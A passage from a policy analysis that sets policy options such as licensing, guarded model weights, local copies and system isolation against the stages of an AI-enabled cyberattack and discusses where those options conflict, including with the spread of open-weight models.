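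| Option | Has a model | Finds a flaw | Reaches the system | Impairs a function | Outpaces recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Some | Some | | | |
| Legal power to block | Main | | | | |
| Narrow licences, identity checks | Main | | | | |
| Guarding weights and answers | Main | | | | |
| Interchangeable suppliers, local copies | | | | Main | Some |
| Contract terms on withdrawal | | | | Main | Some |
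| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Some | | | | Main |
| Fallback without AI | | | | Main | Some |
| Isolation | | | Main | | |
| Early access and repair funding | | Main | Some | | Some |
| Allied guarantees | | Some | | | Main |
| Agreements on targets | | | | Main | |

Several of these options conflict with each other. Strict licensing conflicts most directly with allied defence, because a rule that excludes foreigners also excludes those who keep American bases abroad running. An exception agreed in advance would remove most of that conflict. A power to block models also excludes defenders at home, unless the law lets vetted users keep access to models that are blocked for the public.

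Keeping local copies of models makes their weights harder to guard, and the Pentagon can only limit the number of copies and protect them well. Isolating systems makes it harder to patch them quickly and to use commercial models that run in someone else's data centre. An agreement to stay out of nuclear command networks would conflict with any NSA use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in those networks.

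The administration wants to spread American open-weight models around the world, which conflicts with nearly every restriction on access. It could reconcile the two by encouraging open models that are some months behind the frontier and testing them before release. American developers would then be publishing roughly what Chinese developers had already published, so adversaries would gain little. But an American open model as good at cyberattacks as the best closed ones would give every adversary at once the capabilities that the licences, identity checks and guarded weights are meant to keep from them.
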